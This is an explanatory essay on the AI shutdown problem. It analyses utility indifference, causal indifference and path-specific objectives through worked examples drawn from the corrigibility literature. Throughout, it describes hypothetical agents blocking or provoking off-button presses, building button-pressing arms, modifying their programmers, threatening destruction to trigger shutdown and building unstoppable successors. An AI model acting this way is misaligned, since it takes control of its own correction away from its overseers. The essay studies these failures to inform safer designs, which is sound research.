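# How Corrigibility Designs That Cut Causal Paths Fail When Their Causal Model Is Wrong

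## What do these designs cut, and in what ways can their causal model be wrong?

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates, and ideally assists, its operators' attempts to modify it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion and studied it through a deliberately small case, the shutdown problem. The problem is to write an objective for an agent with an off-button so that the agent does its job, leaves the button alone, and stops when somebody presses it.

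An agent has a reason to interfere with its off-button only if doing so changes its score, which requires a causal path from its actions, through the button, to its score. Several proposed designs remove one link of this path from the agent's objective, which should remove the reason to interfere. Researchers have proved results of this kind for several designs. Each proof assumes a causal model, a description of what influences what, and applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model is accurate.

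### The shutdown problem

In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts, the programmers then press the button or don't, and the agent sees which of the two happened and acts again. Write B for the button event, with B = 1 for a press and B = 0 for no press. The programmers bring two utility functions, that is, numerical scores for outcomes. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt at describing the task. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button at all. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. (Assuming that somebody can write a good U_S is unrealistic, as the paper concedes.) The agent should maximise some combination of the two that meets five desiderata:

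1. The agent shuts down if B = 1.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press, whether by its own hand or by provoking the programmers.
4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues U_N.

An ordinary utility maximiser fails the second of these, even without anything like a survival instinct. For almost any U_N, an agent can achieve more utility by continuing to run than by stopping, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown.

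The obvious remedy is to pay the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that a fixed payment goes wrong in both directions, and some made-up numbers show how. Suppose the task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the programmers will press with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves them alone. The agent also has two manipulative options. One rules out a press and the other raises its probability to 0.9, and either lowers the value of the task from 10 to 9. Its expected utility is then:

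| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the press | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 18.9 |

If shutdown is worth 2, the agent blocks the button. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent provokes a press, and if it cannot reach the button itself, it might deliberately do something harmful so that the programmers press it. At 10, the value of carrying on undisturbed, the agent gains nothing from either manipulation. Any value between 8 and 10.25 would also work in this example, because either manipulation reduces the value of the task by 1. The smaller that reduction, the closer the value of shutdown must be to 10. This target is right only while the task is worth 10. If the agent wins the lottery, it expects more from carrying on and has a new reason to keep people away from the button.

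Soares and colleagues reject penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button, because a penalised agent still gains if the programmers hold false beliefs. It therefore has a reason to search for ways of producing those beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. The researchers would rather not build a system that runs such a search, even if they expect it to find nothing. The main attraction of causal designs seems to be that they try to remove the gain itself, whereas a penalty only discourages some ways of getting it.

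### Conditioning and intervening

Supposing that nobody presses the button can mean observing that nobody does or intervening to make it so, and the difference matters. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that is on with probability 0.5. The probability that the sprinkler is on and the grass is healthy is 0.45, the probability that neither is true is 0.45, and each mixed case has probability 0.05. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If someone instead transplants healthy grass into the garden, the probability that the sprinkler is on stays at 0.5, because the grass doesn't affect the sprinkler.

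Looking over the fence is conditioning. It considers only the cases in which an event happened, including whatever made it happen, and is written with a vertical bar, as in P(sprinkler on | grass healthy) = 0.9. Transplanting grass is an intervention. It sets a variable from outside, so that the usual causes no longer determine it, and is written with a "do", as in P(sprinkler on | do(grass healthy)) = 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as breaking the arrows that point into the variable and leaving the rest of the system as it was.

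The same choice arises with the button. E[U_N | B = 0] is the average of U_N over the cases in which nobody pressed it, usually for some reason, such as that things were going well. E[U_N | do(B = 0)] is the average over good and bad cases alike, with the button forced to stay unpressed, so it can differ a great deal from the first average.

We can't get the second kind of number from data alone. The four probabilities for the garden fit a graph with an arrow from sprinkler to grass just as well as one with the arrow reversed. Someone using the reversed graph would wrongly conclude that transplanting healthy grass makes a running sprinkler 90 per cent likely.

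A third sort of question is counterfactual. Given that this grass is healthy and the sprinkler was on, would it have been healthy with the sprinkler off? Answering this takes more than arrows and experimental averages. Carey points out that two models can agree about the result of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. Two of the designs below rely on answers to counterfactual questions.

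### Reading an incentive off a graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Leaving out an arrow from one variable to another means assuming that the first has no direct influence on the second. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with separate kinds of node for an agent's decisions and its utility.

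Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, draw the shutdown problem this way, with a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The person may ask it to stop. Stripped down, the graph is a single chain:

action → B → shutdown → utility

The chatbot's earlier messages influence whether it receives a shutdown request, the request influences whether it shuts down, and shutting down ends the conversation that determines its score. The paper's version adds a decision between the request and the shutdown, to represent a chatbot that receives the request but opens a new chat window instead of shutting down.

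An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if it can gain utility by influencing X. Everitt and colleagues define this formally using U_{X_d}, the utility that would result if X had the value it would take under some decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The incentive is present if, given what the agent has observed, the expectation of U_{X_d} differs from the expectation of U under every optimal policy. Less formally, if the agent had a second copy of its decision that affected the world only through X, it would have the incentive if its utility depended on how it used that copy.

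Their theorem lets one check for this incentive by looking at the graph. A graph with a single decision permits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, runs from the decision to utility through X. Without such a path there is no incentive. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to utility, changing X does not affect utility. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who cares about test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. She has a control incentive over attendance, but not over whether students fall ill, because her decision cannot affect illness even though illness affects attendance.

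In the chatbot's graph, B lies on the path from action to utility, so the graph permits an incentive to steer the conversation away from any request to stop. Deleting the arrow from action to B removes that path. This is useful because a designer can draw the conclusion without knowing any of the numbers, such as how persuasive the chatbot is or how often people ask it to stop.

The criterion has limits even when the graph is right. It doesn't rank incentives by strength, and a yes means only that some set of numbers compatible with the graph would produce the incentive. It also covers only whether the agent would gain by influencing a variable, so an agent with no such incentive may still change the variable as a side effect of something else.

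Another limit appears when other parts of the system adapt. In a later post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a learning system in which an actor picks actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no causal path runs from the actor's action through the state of the world to that score. Yet the actor behaves as if it wanted to control the state, because the critic has learned to predict the rewards that depend on the state.

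### Four ways to remove the route

Utility indifference adds a compensating term to U_S so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. In the 2015 version, designers compute this term by conditioning, and the agent then picks its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed nobody would press the button. The arrow between action and B stays in the calculation, but the term is meant to leave the agent nothing to gain by using it. Carey and Everitt draw this as a cut there, which is close but not strictly accurate.

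Causal indifference does make the cut. The agent maximises a fixed weighting of U_N under do(B = 0) and U_S under do(B = 1). The Alignment Forum post *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* gives the objective, up to a constant factor, as

q · E[U_N | do(B = 0)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(B = 1)]

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Both terms set the button from outside, so pushing it or guarding it changes neither of them. The U_S term also gives the agent a reason to stay capable of shutting down, which the payment in utility indifference does not.

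A counterfactual objective depends on whether somebody would have pressed the button if the agent had followed a default policy, rather than on whether somebody actually pressed it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate it with a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later earns reward for selling drinks to people who wear them. Without a correction, the robot gives everybody a wristband. Their fix makes the drinks reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID, which removes the causal path from the wristbands the robot actually hands out to its later reward.

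Path-specific objectives generalise this by letting the designer mark which causal paths count. The agent then maximises only the effects of its action along those paths. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the method to protect "delicate state", a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The objective removes the paths from the action to the delicate state and scores the action as though that state had developed under some default.

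Farquhar and colleagues count causal indifference and several versions of the counterfactual objective as special cases of their own scheme. In all three designs, something other than the agent's present choice must supply the button's value. Causal indifference uses a weighting that the designer fixes, and the other two use a default. The source of the value must not depend on anything the agent can affect, or the incentive returns through that source.

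None of these designs solves the whole shutdown problem, even with a perfect causal model. Soares and colleagues found in 2015 that no proposal met all five desiderata, and Carey and Everitt reached a similar conclusion in 2023 for the algorithms they reviewed. An agent under utility indifference will not give up any utility to make its subagents obey a shutdown command. An agent under causal indifference has no particular reason to keep its operator well informed. These faults lie in the objectives, so better causal knowledge would not fix them, and errors in the model are a separate source of failure.

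### Where the model can be wrong

The graph may have missing, extra or reversed arrows. Suppose the designers include the button in their graph but omit the power cable, which the operator can also pull. After they cut the arrow from the agent's action to the button, every path in their graph is safe, but in reality the action can still affect the agent's utility through the cable. An extra arrow does less harm to this kind of check because it only makes the criterion flag an incentive that the agent cannot have. A reversed arrow combines both errors, since the graph lacks the real arrow and contains a false one.

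Omitted variables are probably the most common source of missing arrows. Every causal model leaves out most of the world and assumes that what it leaves out stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas grill whose flame, in the model, depends on the gas level and the igniter. The flame also depends on oxygen, which the model can safely ignore as long as there is enough of it. Such omissions are riskier when the model includes an agent with many options, because the agent may be able to change what the designers treat as fixed.

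The button event B may be wrongly defined. It could stand for the operator's wish to stop the agent, for a finger on the button, or for the signal that reaches the software. In a model without faulty wiring or distracted operators, these coincide in every possible history, and Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their formalism cannot distinguish events that coincide in this way. In practice they do not always coincide, and an agent whose objective ignores its influence on the signal may still gain from influencing the operator's wish.

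The model may be wrong about the default, which is what would have happened under a policy that the agent is not following. A counterfactual objective needs this to be correct. The wristband repair works because, in the model, an ID check always reveals the customer's age. If good forged IDs are in circulation, some minors would also have had a wristband after an ID check, and a reward based on that counterfactual rewards the agent for serving them.

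Finally, the causal model may have the right arrows but the wrong probabilities. Such an error doesn't affect the path criterion, which uses no probabilities. But the indifference payment is the difference between two expected values, so an error in either one shifts the payment by the same amount.

It does not seem possible to avoid these problems by inferring an agent's incentives from its behaviour or from statistics, without a causal model. Carey and colleagues cite an argument that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. Everitt and colleagues list the need to know the causal relationships as a limitation of their method, but note that these relationships often follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. This is fair for an arrow that somebody programmed, such as the one from the reward code to the agent's score, but less convincing for arrows that pass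 through an operator's thinking.

### The world, the designer's model and the agent's model

A deployed agent involves two models, although so far we have referred only to "the model". The designer proves theorems in one. The agent chooses its actions using the other, which may be learned from data and may be much more detailed. Both models describe the world, where the actions have their consequences.

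Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent knows and uses the true model. They add that if the agent's estimate differs from the truth, designers should apply all their methods using the agent's estimate. Suppose the designer's model puts the value of carrying on at 10, so the agent receives a compensatory reward of 10 for being shut down. If the agent's own model puts that value at 12, the agent expects to lose 2 if the shutdown button is pressed, so it has a reason to prevent the press. If its model puts the value at 8, it has a reason to cause the press. This is true whichever model is right, because indifference depends on what the agent expects. The reward must therefore equal the agent's own estimate of the value of carrying on.

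Cutting the causal paths guarantees only that the agent has no incentive to influence the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues say that their proof applies to the edited graph, with the arrows removed, because the trained agent is optimal in that graph. The real environment still contains those causal links, so they note that the agent's policy may systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect. For example, an agent might schedule its heaviest work at night because electricity is cheap then, which would make the operators less likely to press the shutdown button because they are asleep.

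The opposite mismatch, where the agent knows of a path that the designer missed, looks more dangerous. In the power cable case, the designer's proof contains no error, but the agent still has an incentive to protect the cable once its own model includes the cable. More capable agents make this problem worse because they will tend to find more of the real paths. In the forged ID case, a robot that knows about forgeries, built by designers who do not, will sell a drink to a sixteen-year-old with a good fake because it correctly calculates that he would have passed the check.

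## Why does an agent made indifferent to its off-button manage the news?

Utility indifference fails even when the designer's and the agent's models both match the world perfectly. It fails because designers compute the compensating utility by conditioning on whether somebody pressed the button, and the agent can change which cases meet that condition.

### From a detonator to a payment

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to set off explosives that would destroy it. An ordinary agent that planned to turn on its makers would first take control of the explosives or the person. An agent that valued being blown up as highly as succeeding would skip that step because it makes the plan more likely to fail, so the person could still destroy it.

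To make such an agent, Armstrong adjusts its utility function around a single chance event, such as a quantum measurement wired to the explosives. He groups possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. Within each group, he takes the worlds where the event sets off the explosives, subtracts their average utility, and adds the average utility of the worlds where it doesn't, so both sets of worlds have the same average. He proves that, before the event, the agent makes the same decisions however likely the event is to set off the explosives. The adjustment works even if nobody understands what the utility function rewards.

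Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapted the idea to agents whose utility function changes while they run. Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong among them, applied a variation of it to the shutdown problem. If a is the agent's first action, its utility is

U = U_N if B = 0

U = U_S + f(a) if B = 1

and the payment is

f(a) = E[U_N | B = 0; a] − E[U_S | B = 1; a]

where "; a" means that the expectation assumes the agent takes action a. The first term is a bonus for what the agent would have achieved without a press, so that it has no reason to prevent one. The second term takes away whatever the agent expects to get in the event of a press, so that it has no reason to cause one. In a longer interaction, f contains a bonus and a deduction for every partial history, which is how the balance is supposed to survive something like a lottery win.

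### What the agent maximises

Once the agent sees a press, its first action is in the past, so f(a) is a constant. Adding the same constant to every remaining option doesn't change which one is best, so the agent acts exactly like a U_S-maximiser and shuts down, which is Theorem 3 of the paper. The definition of f is therefore not circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press and U contains f, because the value of f doesn't affect what the agent does then.

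For the first action, we can take the two cases separately. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects

E[U | B = 0; a] = E[U_N | B = 0; a].

If somebody does, it expects

E[U | B = 1; a] = E[U_S | B = 1; a] + f(a)

= E[U_S | B = 1; a] + E[U_N | B = 0; a] − E[U_S | B = 1; a]

= E[U_N | B = 0; a].

The two cases have the same value, so the overall average has that value too, whatever the probability of a press:

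E[U; a] = E[U_N | B = 0; a].

It follows that the agent prefers whichever of any two first actions has the higher E[U_N | B = 0; a], and it won't give up any of this quantity merely to make a press more or less likely (Theorem 4). Equivalently, the agent acts like a U_N-maximiser that is sure nobody will press the button (Theorem 5).

This can still leave the agent with an incentive to prevent or cause a press, because the action a affects E[U_N | B = 0; a] in two ways. It can make the unpressed cases go better or change which cases are unpressed.

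The method also has a technical problem when the agent is certain that somebody will press the button, because there are no unpressed cases to average over. Armstrong warned in 2010 that such an agent might divide zero by zero. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, encountered this when simulating an agent that manages a car factory and can lobby people to press its button earlier or later. The agent routinely foresaw the press with certainty, which left the 2015 compensation term undefined. Holtman had the simulator replace undefined terms with zero, and the agent lobbied to postpone the press.

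### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate the main failure with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 under U_N if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses the off-button if the coin lands tails. To fill in the remaining numbers, suppose that a proper shutdown is worth 0 under U_S and that people press the button only rarely, without regard to the coin. If they leave it alone this time, the agent gets:

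| First action | On heads | On tails | Payment for a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 10, all from the payment | 10 | 10 |

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | B = 0] and the payment are both 10. On tails, the arm presses the button, and the agent shuts down and receives the payment of 10. The agent would give up almost 5 units of utility to build this arm.

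The effect grows as good outcomes become rarer. Suppose a gamble has a one in a thousand chance of yielding 1,000 and otherwise yields nothing. An ordinary maximiser values it at 1, but an indifferent agent values it at 1,000 if it has arranged for its off-button to be pressed whenever the gamble yields nothing.

Holtman reproduced this behaviour in the simulated car factory. The agent could build a free button-pressing arm and then gamble. It made twice the usual number of cars if it won, but if it lost, it made none and the arm pressed the button. Holtman tried chances of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. An agent with no compensation term gambled only at 0.7, whereas the agent with the 2015 term gambled at all of them, even at 0.3, where it could expect 6 cars instead of the usual 10.

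In the mirror case, a mechanism already exists that presses the button if the coin lands heads. The button stays unpressed only on tails, so the agent expects 0. Dismantling the mechanism would raise this to 5, which gives the agent a reason to do so. The programmers themselves could be the mechanism. If U_N is mistaken, an event that the agent counts as excellent news may prompt them to press the button. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent would then have an incentive to modify the programmers so that they no longer react to the event by pressing it.

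An agent that can't reach its own off-button can get people to press it. It commits in advance to doing something destructive whenever events go badly for its goals, expecting the programmers to respond by shutting it down. If they reliably do, the agent counts the damage as no loss, because the damage occurs only in cases where they press the button.

The failure doesn't depend on the payment. Jessica Taylor, who proposed causal indifference, devised an example with an agent that maximises a fixed mixture, q · E[U_N | B = 0] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | B = 1]. This is the objective of causal indifference with conditioning in place of intervention. The agent draws between 1 and 10 units of material, with each number equally likely, and makes one object per unit. After the draw, it can press a button that changes its task from making paperclips to making staples.

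With q at one half, an agent that ignores the draw when deciding whether to press scores 5.5. The best policy is to press exactly when the draw is 10. The pressed cases then all have 10 units and the unpressed cases average 5, so the agent scores 7.5. This score gives the draw of 10 a weight of one half, although that draw comes up one time in ten. Under the 2015 payment, the agent could score 10 by committing to press on every draw except 10.

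*Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, applies the same reasoning to an asteroid that has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Earth. The agent gives the cases where the button is not pressed a fixed weight of 0.75. It takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. Its objective then gives a strike a weight of only 0.25, although the actual chance of a strike is still 99 per cent.

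### Evidence of the agent's own making

P(heads | B = 0) is 0.5 if the agent only watches and 1 if it builds the arm, though the coin is fair either way. Someone who knew about the arm and found the button unpressed would be right to infer heads by conditioning on B = 0. But conditioning is the wrong way to set compensation, which should depend on how much the agent lost because of the press. On tails it lost nothing, because it would have scored 0 anyway, yet the formula gives it the average score of the unpressed cases, all of which are heads.

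The agent can know that the coin will land tails half the time and that the arm has no effect on the toss. It still builds the arm because its utility function gives it 10 on tails.

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had performed. The usual objection is that an act can be good news without doing any good. For example, people who see doctors are ill more often than people who don't, so staying away from the doctor might count as good news about a person's health without improving it. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that the theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", and the off-button problem takes its name from this phrase.

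The comparison is apt but inexact. An evidential decision theorist conditions on their own act, whereas the designers wrote this agent's utility function to condition on a button press that the act helps to cause. Giving the agent a better decision theory would therefore not help if that part of the utility function stayed the same. Soares and colleagues suggest that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, but they leave the details to later work.

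### Successors that don't stop

An agent that ignores the possibility of a press also has no reason to prepare for one. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to start a construction project and must write the software for its heavy machinery. It can write software that brings the machines safely to a halt when somebody presses the off-button, or software that doesn't. Suppose the safe version costs 0.01 in U_N, and that machinery which keeps running after a press is worth −1,000 under U_S:

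| Machinery | E[U_N \| B = 0] | E[U_S \| B = 1] | Payment | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Keeps running | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the machinery that keeps running. The payment subtracts the expected value of U_S, so a larger payment exactly cancels any loss from a worse shutdown. More generally, by Theorem 6, if one action has a higher E[U_N | B = 0] and another has a higher E[U_S | B = 1], the agent takes the first, however small its advantage and however large the other's. Likewise, when the agent rewrites its own code, it will drop its shutdown routine if keeping it lowers E[U_N | B = 0] at all. Arbital's suggested rule of thumb against such designs is never to put a negative sign in front of a utility function.

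Soares and colleagues consider this failure harder to repair than the coin problem, and they seem to be right. U_S drops out of any correction term that subtracts its full expected value, so conditioning doesn't cause this failure. They also see a conflict between two of their own desiderata. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until somebody presses the button will choose the cheaper software, because a U_N-maximiser would. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent under utility indifference obeys a shutdown request, but only by assuming that the first action it prefers always leaves it able to obey.

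*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) reports a related failure for a cruder compensating reward, equal to the value the agent expects once it has reached the state in which the button works. The agent may still avoid that state or turn itself into an agent without a button. It might even gain slightly by doing so, because it could use the button's parts for something else.

Holtman argues that the 2015 result is partly an artefact of the model. Soares and colleagues place the utility function outside the simulated world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world and uses a different compensation term. The resulting agent refuses changes to its reward function that would make its successor behave differently, unless it gets enough in return. It refused to give up its compensation term for four extra petrol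 cars but accepted six, so it does protect the term, though only weakly.

This protection seems to cover only the agent's own reward function. Holtman's balancing term subtracts what an agent devoted to shutdown would achieve in the same world, and machinery that can't be stopped would lower that figure and the real agent's score equally. The construction example therefore appears to hold despite the objection.

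### What Armstrong's version avoids, and what it keeps

Armstrong's 2010 construction doesn't reward building the arm. It compares worlds with the same history, so it compares a press after tails with no press after tails, which is worth 0. Armstrong does let an agent that can't yet tell two histories apart pool them and compute a single correction for both. But the proof that this shortcut is safe assumes that the event is independent of everything before it. The 2015 payment in effect pools heads and tails, and the arm breaks the independence.

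A person's decision to press a button usually depends on what came before. *indifference utility functions*, a short note that restates Armstrong's method for an agent switching between two utility functions, deals with this by adding a chance event after the press, so that the press occasionally fails. The bonus is the U_N that the agent would expect if somebody pressed the button and the press failed. In the coin example, the agent gets 0 if a press on tails fails, so the arm is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5, the same as watching.

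The fix also works for Taylor's draws. Suppose the agent builds a device that presses the button on any draw from 1 to 5. The unpressed draws average 8, so the 2015 compensation makes the device worth 8. With the occasional failure, the pressed half of the draws counts at its own average of 3, so the device is worth 5.5, which is what the agent would expect without it.

Holtman's simulation also supports this. The compensating reward there depends on the actual state of the world at the time of the press, and the agent that received it declined the gamble whenever the odds were against it. At even odds or better, it was still willing to build the arm, which it could do at no loss.

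All this relies on the causal assumption that the agent can't influence whether a press fails. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if none of the agent's policies can change its probability. Their proofs about agents that act as if an event were impossible cover only unriggable events. An agent that could make presses fail only after heads would be managing the news again.

Even when the assumption holds, the agent plans as if a press will never take effect, and it will bet on this at any odds. It will accept a bet that wins 1 if it is never shut down and loses 1,000 if it is, even if it knows that a shutdown is 99 per cent likely. Soares and colleagues mention such bad gambles as a remaining fault of Armstrong's version.

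They also write that his version avoids the problem with successors, but they don't explain how. That claim is hard to reconcile with the formula in *indifference utility functions*, which adds U_S after an effective press and subtracts its expected value, so that the agent again has no reason to care how well the shutdown goes. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge a similar weakness in their own corrective rewards, which an agent could delete without gaining or losing any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new reward. By the algebra above, this would leave the agent a small stake in U_S, so it would accept a small loss to keep its successors obedient. It would also have a small reason to cause a press whenever it expected U_S to be positive.

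## Does intervening on the button, instead of conditioning on it, solve the problem?

If designers intervene in the right place, the agent no longer has a reason to build the arm. But it then plans as if the button's position had nothing to do with the people standing next to it. Designers can either drop the compensating term and score every action under both button settings, or keep the term and change how they compute it.

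### The coin under causal indifference

Causal indifference drops the payment and maximises q · E[U_N | do(B = 0)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(B = 1)]. Taylor proposed it in 2016, and Carey and Everitt use a version that gives the two terms equal weight. The idea also applies beyond buttons. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor formalised Chris Olah's suggestion for an agent that seeks reward but ignores any effect it has through the source code that issues the reward, and so gains nothing by rewriting that code.

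In the coin example, do(B = 0) holds the button up even if the arm pushes it. The coin still lands heads half the time, so E[U_N | do(B = 0)] is ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5 with or without the arm. A proper shutdown is worth 0 either way. The agent is therefore indifferent to the arm if using it has no other effect on utility, and just watches the toss if using it lowers utility at all. Intervening also gives the right result in the other examples. Taylor's draw of 1 to 10 units has an expected value of 5.5 under every rule about when to press, and the asteroid still has a 99 per cent chance of striking whatever the agent commits to.

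Intervening also removes the undefined terms in Holtman's simulation, because an agent can work out what would happen if the button were kept unpressed, even when the agent is certain that somebody will press it.

Causal indifference also fixes the construction machinery problem, which conditioning didn't cause. It adds U_S, whereas the 2015 payment subtracts it. With q at one half, machinery that stops on command scores ½ · 9.99 + ½ · 0 = 4.995, and machinery that keeps running scores ½ · 10 − ½ · 1,000 = −495. The agent builds the machinery that stops, and would do so for any weight on U_S above about one in 100,000.

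The designer chooses that weight, though, and the agent uses it in place of the real probability of a press. If people press the button one time in a million, an agent with q at one half will still give up 5 units of U_N to gain 6 units of U_S. This is a drawback of cutting the arrow, but an agent that used the real probability would have a reason to change that probability.

### A payment that ignores the coin

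The 2015 paper had already circulated in October 2014, when So8res (2014), in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, announced it on the forum LessWrong. So8res is the username of Nate Soares, the paper's first author. Two readers, Karl and lackofcheese, suggested repairs in the comments, and So8res rewrote their idea as

U = U_N + E[U_S | do(B = 1)] if B = 0

U = U_S + E[U_N | do(B = 0)] if B = 1.

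Nothing here has a negative sign, so the agent still cares how well a shutdown would go. So8res thought this seemed to meet all five desiderata but was not too confident, because the researchers had taken a while to notice the managing-the-news problem in their first version.

The agent still builds the arm, so the caution was justified. So8res explained later in the thread that the expectation uses the agent's model from before the observation, with only the button changed. The utility added after a press is therefore 5, the average over heads and tails, regardless of how the coin fell. With the arm in place, the agent gets 10 on heads. On tails the arm presses the button, and the agent gets 0 for shutting down plus the added 5. Building the arm therefore averages 7.5, compared with 5 for watching, so the agent would give up almost 2.5 units of utility to build it.

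Under this formula, a press replaces the value of a bad outcome with the gamble's average value. This is milder than the 2015 formula, which replaces it with the average of only the cases the agent has left unpressed. The gamble with a one in a thousand chance of yielding 1,000 was worth 1,000 to the 2015 agent and is worth just under 2 to this one. But the formula gives no such protection when a gamble can lose. A bet with even odds of winning or losing 1,000 has an average of 0, so an agent that arranges a press after every loss gets 1,000 half the time and 0 otherwise. It values the bet at 500 and would turn down a certain 400 to take it.

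Karl's version avoids this. After a press, it gives the agent as much utility as a U_N-maximiser could still have achieved from the agent's actual situation. On tails, that amount is 0, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

| How the objective treats a press | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by conditioning (2015) | 5 | 10 |
| Payment by intervention, averaged over the coin | 5 | 7.5 |
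| Payment with the coin held fixed | 5 | 5 |
| Causal indifference, U_N term | 5 | 5 |

The commenters had nearly spelled this out. lackofcheese's first attempt in effect maximised E[U_N | B = 0] + E[U_S | B = 1], and Karl pointed out that such an agent manages the news, wanting the button pressed after bad news for U_N and left unpressed after bad news for U_S. They then agreed that the comparison has to keep the agent's actual observation. So8res's rewrite dropped that observation, but lackofcheese called it a more elegant presentation of the same idea, and nobody in the thread mentioned the difference.

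Armstrong did find another flaw. Suppose a stranger offers to take 1 unit of U_N from the agent now and give back 2 if the button is not pressed (B = 0). If people are certain to press the button, accepting always loses 1. But the agent's compensation is based on E[U_N | do(B = 0)], which assumes the button is not pressed. Under that assumption the deal gains −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent accepts.

So8res replied that if the refund depends on whether people physically push the button, the agent can decline, because the intervention changes only the recorded signal and not what people do. If the refund depends on the signal itself, the agent pays. So8res concluded, "Yep, it's blackmailable". The obvious patch is to have the agent plan as though nobody else could see the signal or act on it, which So8res called "horribly hacky". Armstrong thought a rule against any deal that exploits the agent's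 own algorithm would be too rigid.

Karl's payment also seems to survive this deal. It leaves the button down and changes only what the agent does next, so the refund never arrives and the deal is worth −1.

Even with the coin held fixed, a large enough gain in U_N can outweigh the agent's concern for shutdown. As lackofcheese noted, an agent that thinks it must take over the world to save it might decide that building obedient subagents isn't worth the added risk of failure. Scaling up U_S would prevent this but would also make the agent timid about small decisions. The suggested fix was a U_S that penalises large failures to shut down more than small ones, but this makes the design depend even more on U_S, which nobody yet knows how to write.

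### Paying at the moment of the press

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, still presented the shutdown problem as unsolved. They argued that adjusting the agent's utility to make it indifferent to the button amounts to making the agent believe that nobody can ever press the button, so it would terrify its user after every setback. A LessWrong contributor disagreed, arguing that utility indifference plus a known tweak fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two utility functions without giving it a reason to control the switch.

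In the contributor's example, Bob is walking across London to Tower Bridge. He earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If somebody presses it, a device records where Bob is, estimates both journey times, and adjusts his reward so that his expected total stays the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

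With the tweak, the device does its calculation when the button is pressed, using the traffic at that moment. If Bob runs into a jam and presses the button, his adjusted reward still includes the delay, so he can't use a press to avoid the loss from the jam. Both actions are again worth 5 in the coin example. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this kind of goal a seamless transition, in which the agent acts as if it didn't anticipate the change. They distinguish it from effective disbelief, in which the agent acts as if an event could never happen. Soares and Yudkowsky's objection about terrifying the user applies to the 2015 payment but not to this one.

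The contributor is right about the problem, but the problem is very narrow. As the contributor says, Bob won't spend even one extra second on a route that passes near both places. The device will make up any loss, so he has no reason to prepare for a change of destination. For the same reason, an agent under this scheme would still build the machinery that can't stop.

The device must also know everything that Bob knows. Suppose Bob has heard that the road to the bridge is closed and the walk will take 60 minutes, while the device still expects 20. If he presses the button, he collects a reward calculated for a 20-minute walk and gains £40. The 7.5 in the coin example arises in the same way, because the agent has seen the coin and can choose when to collect, while the payer hasn't seen it and has to average over the outcomes.

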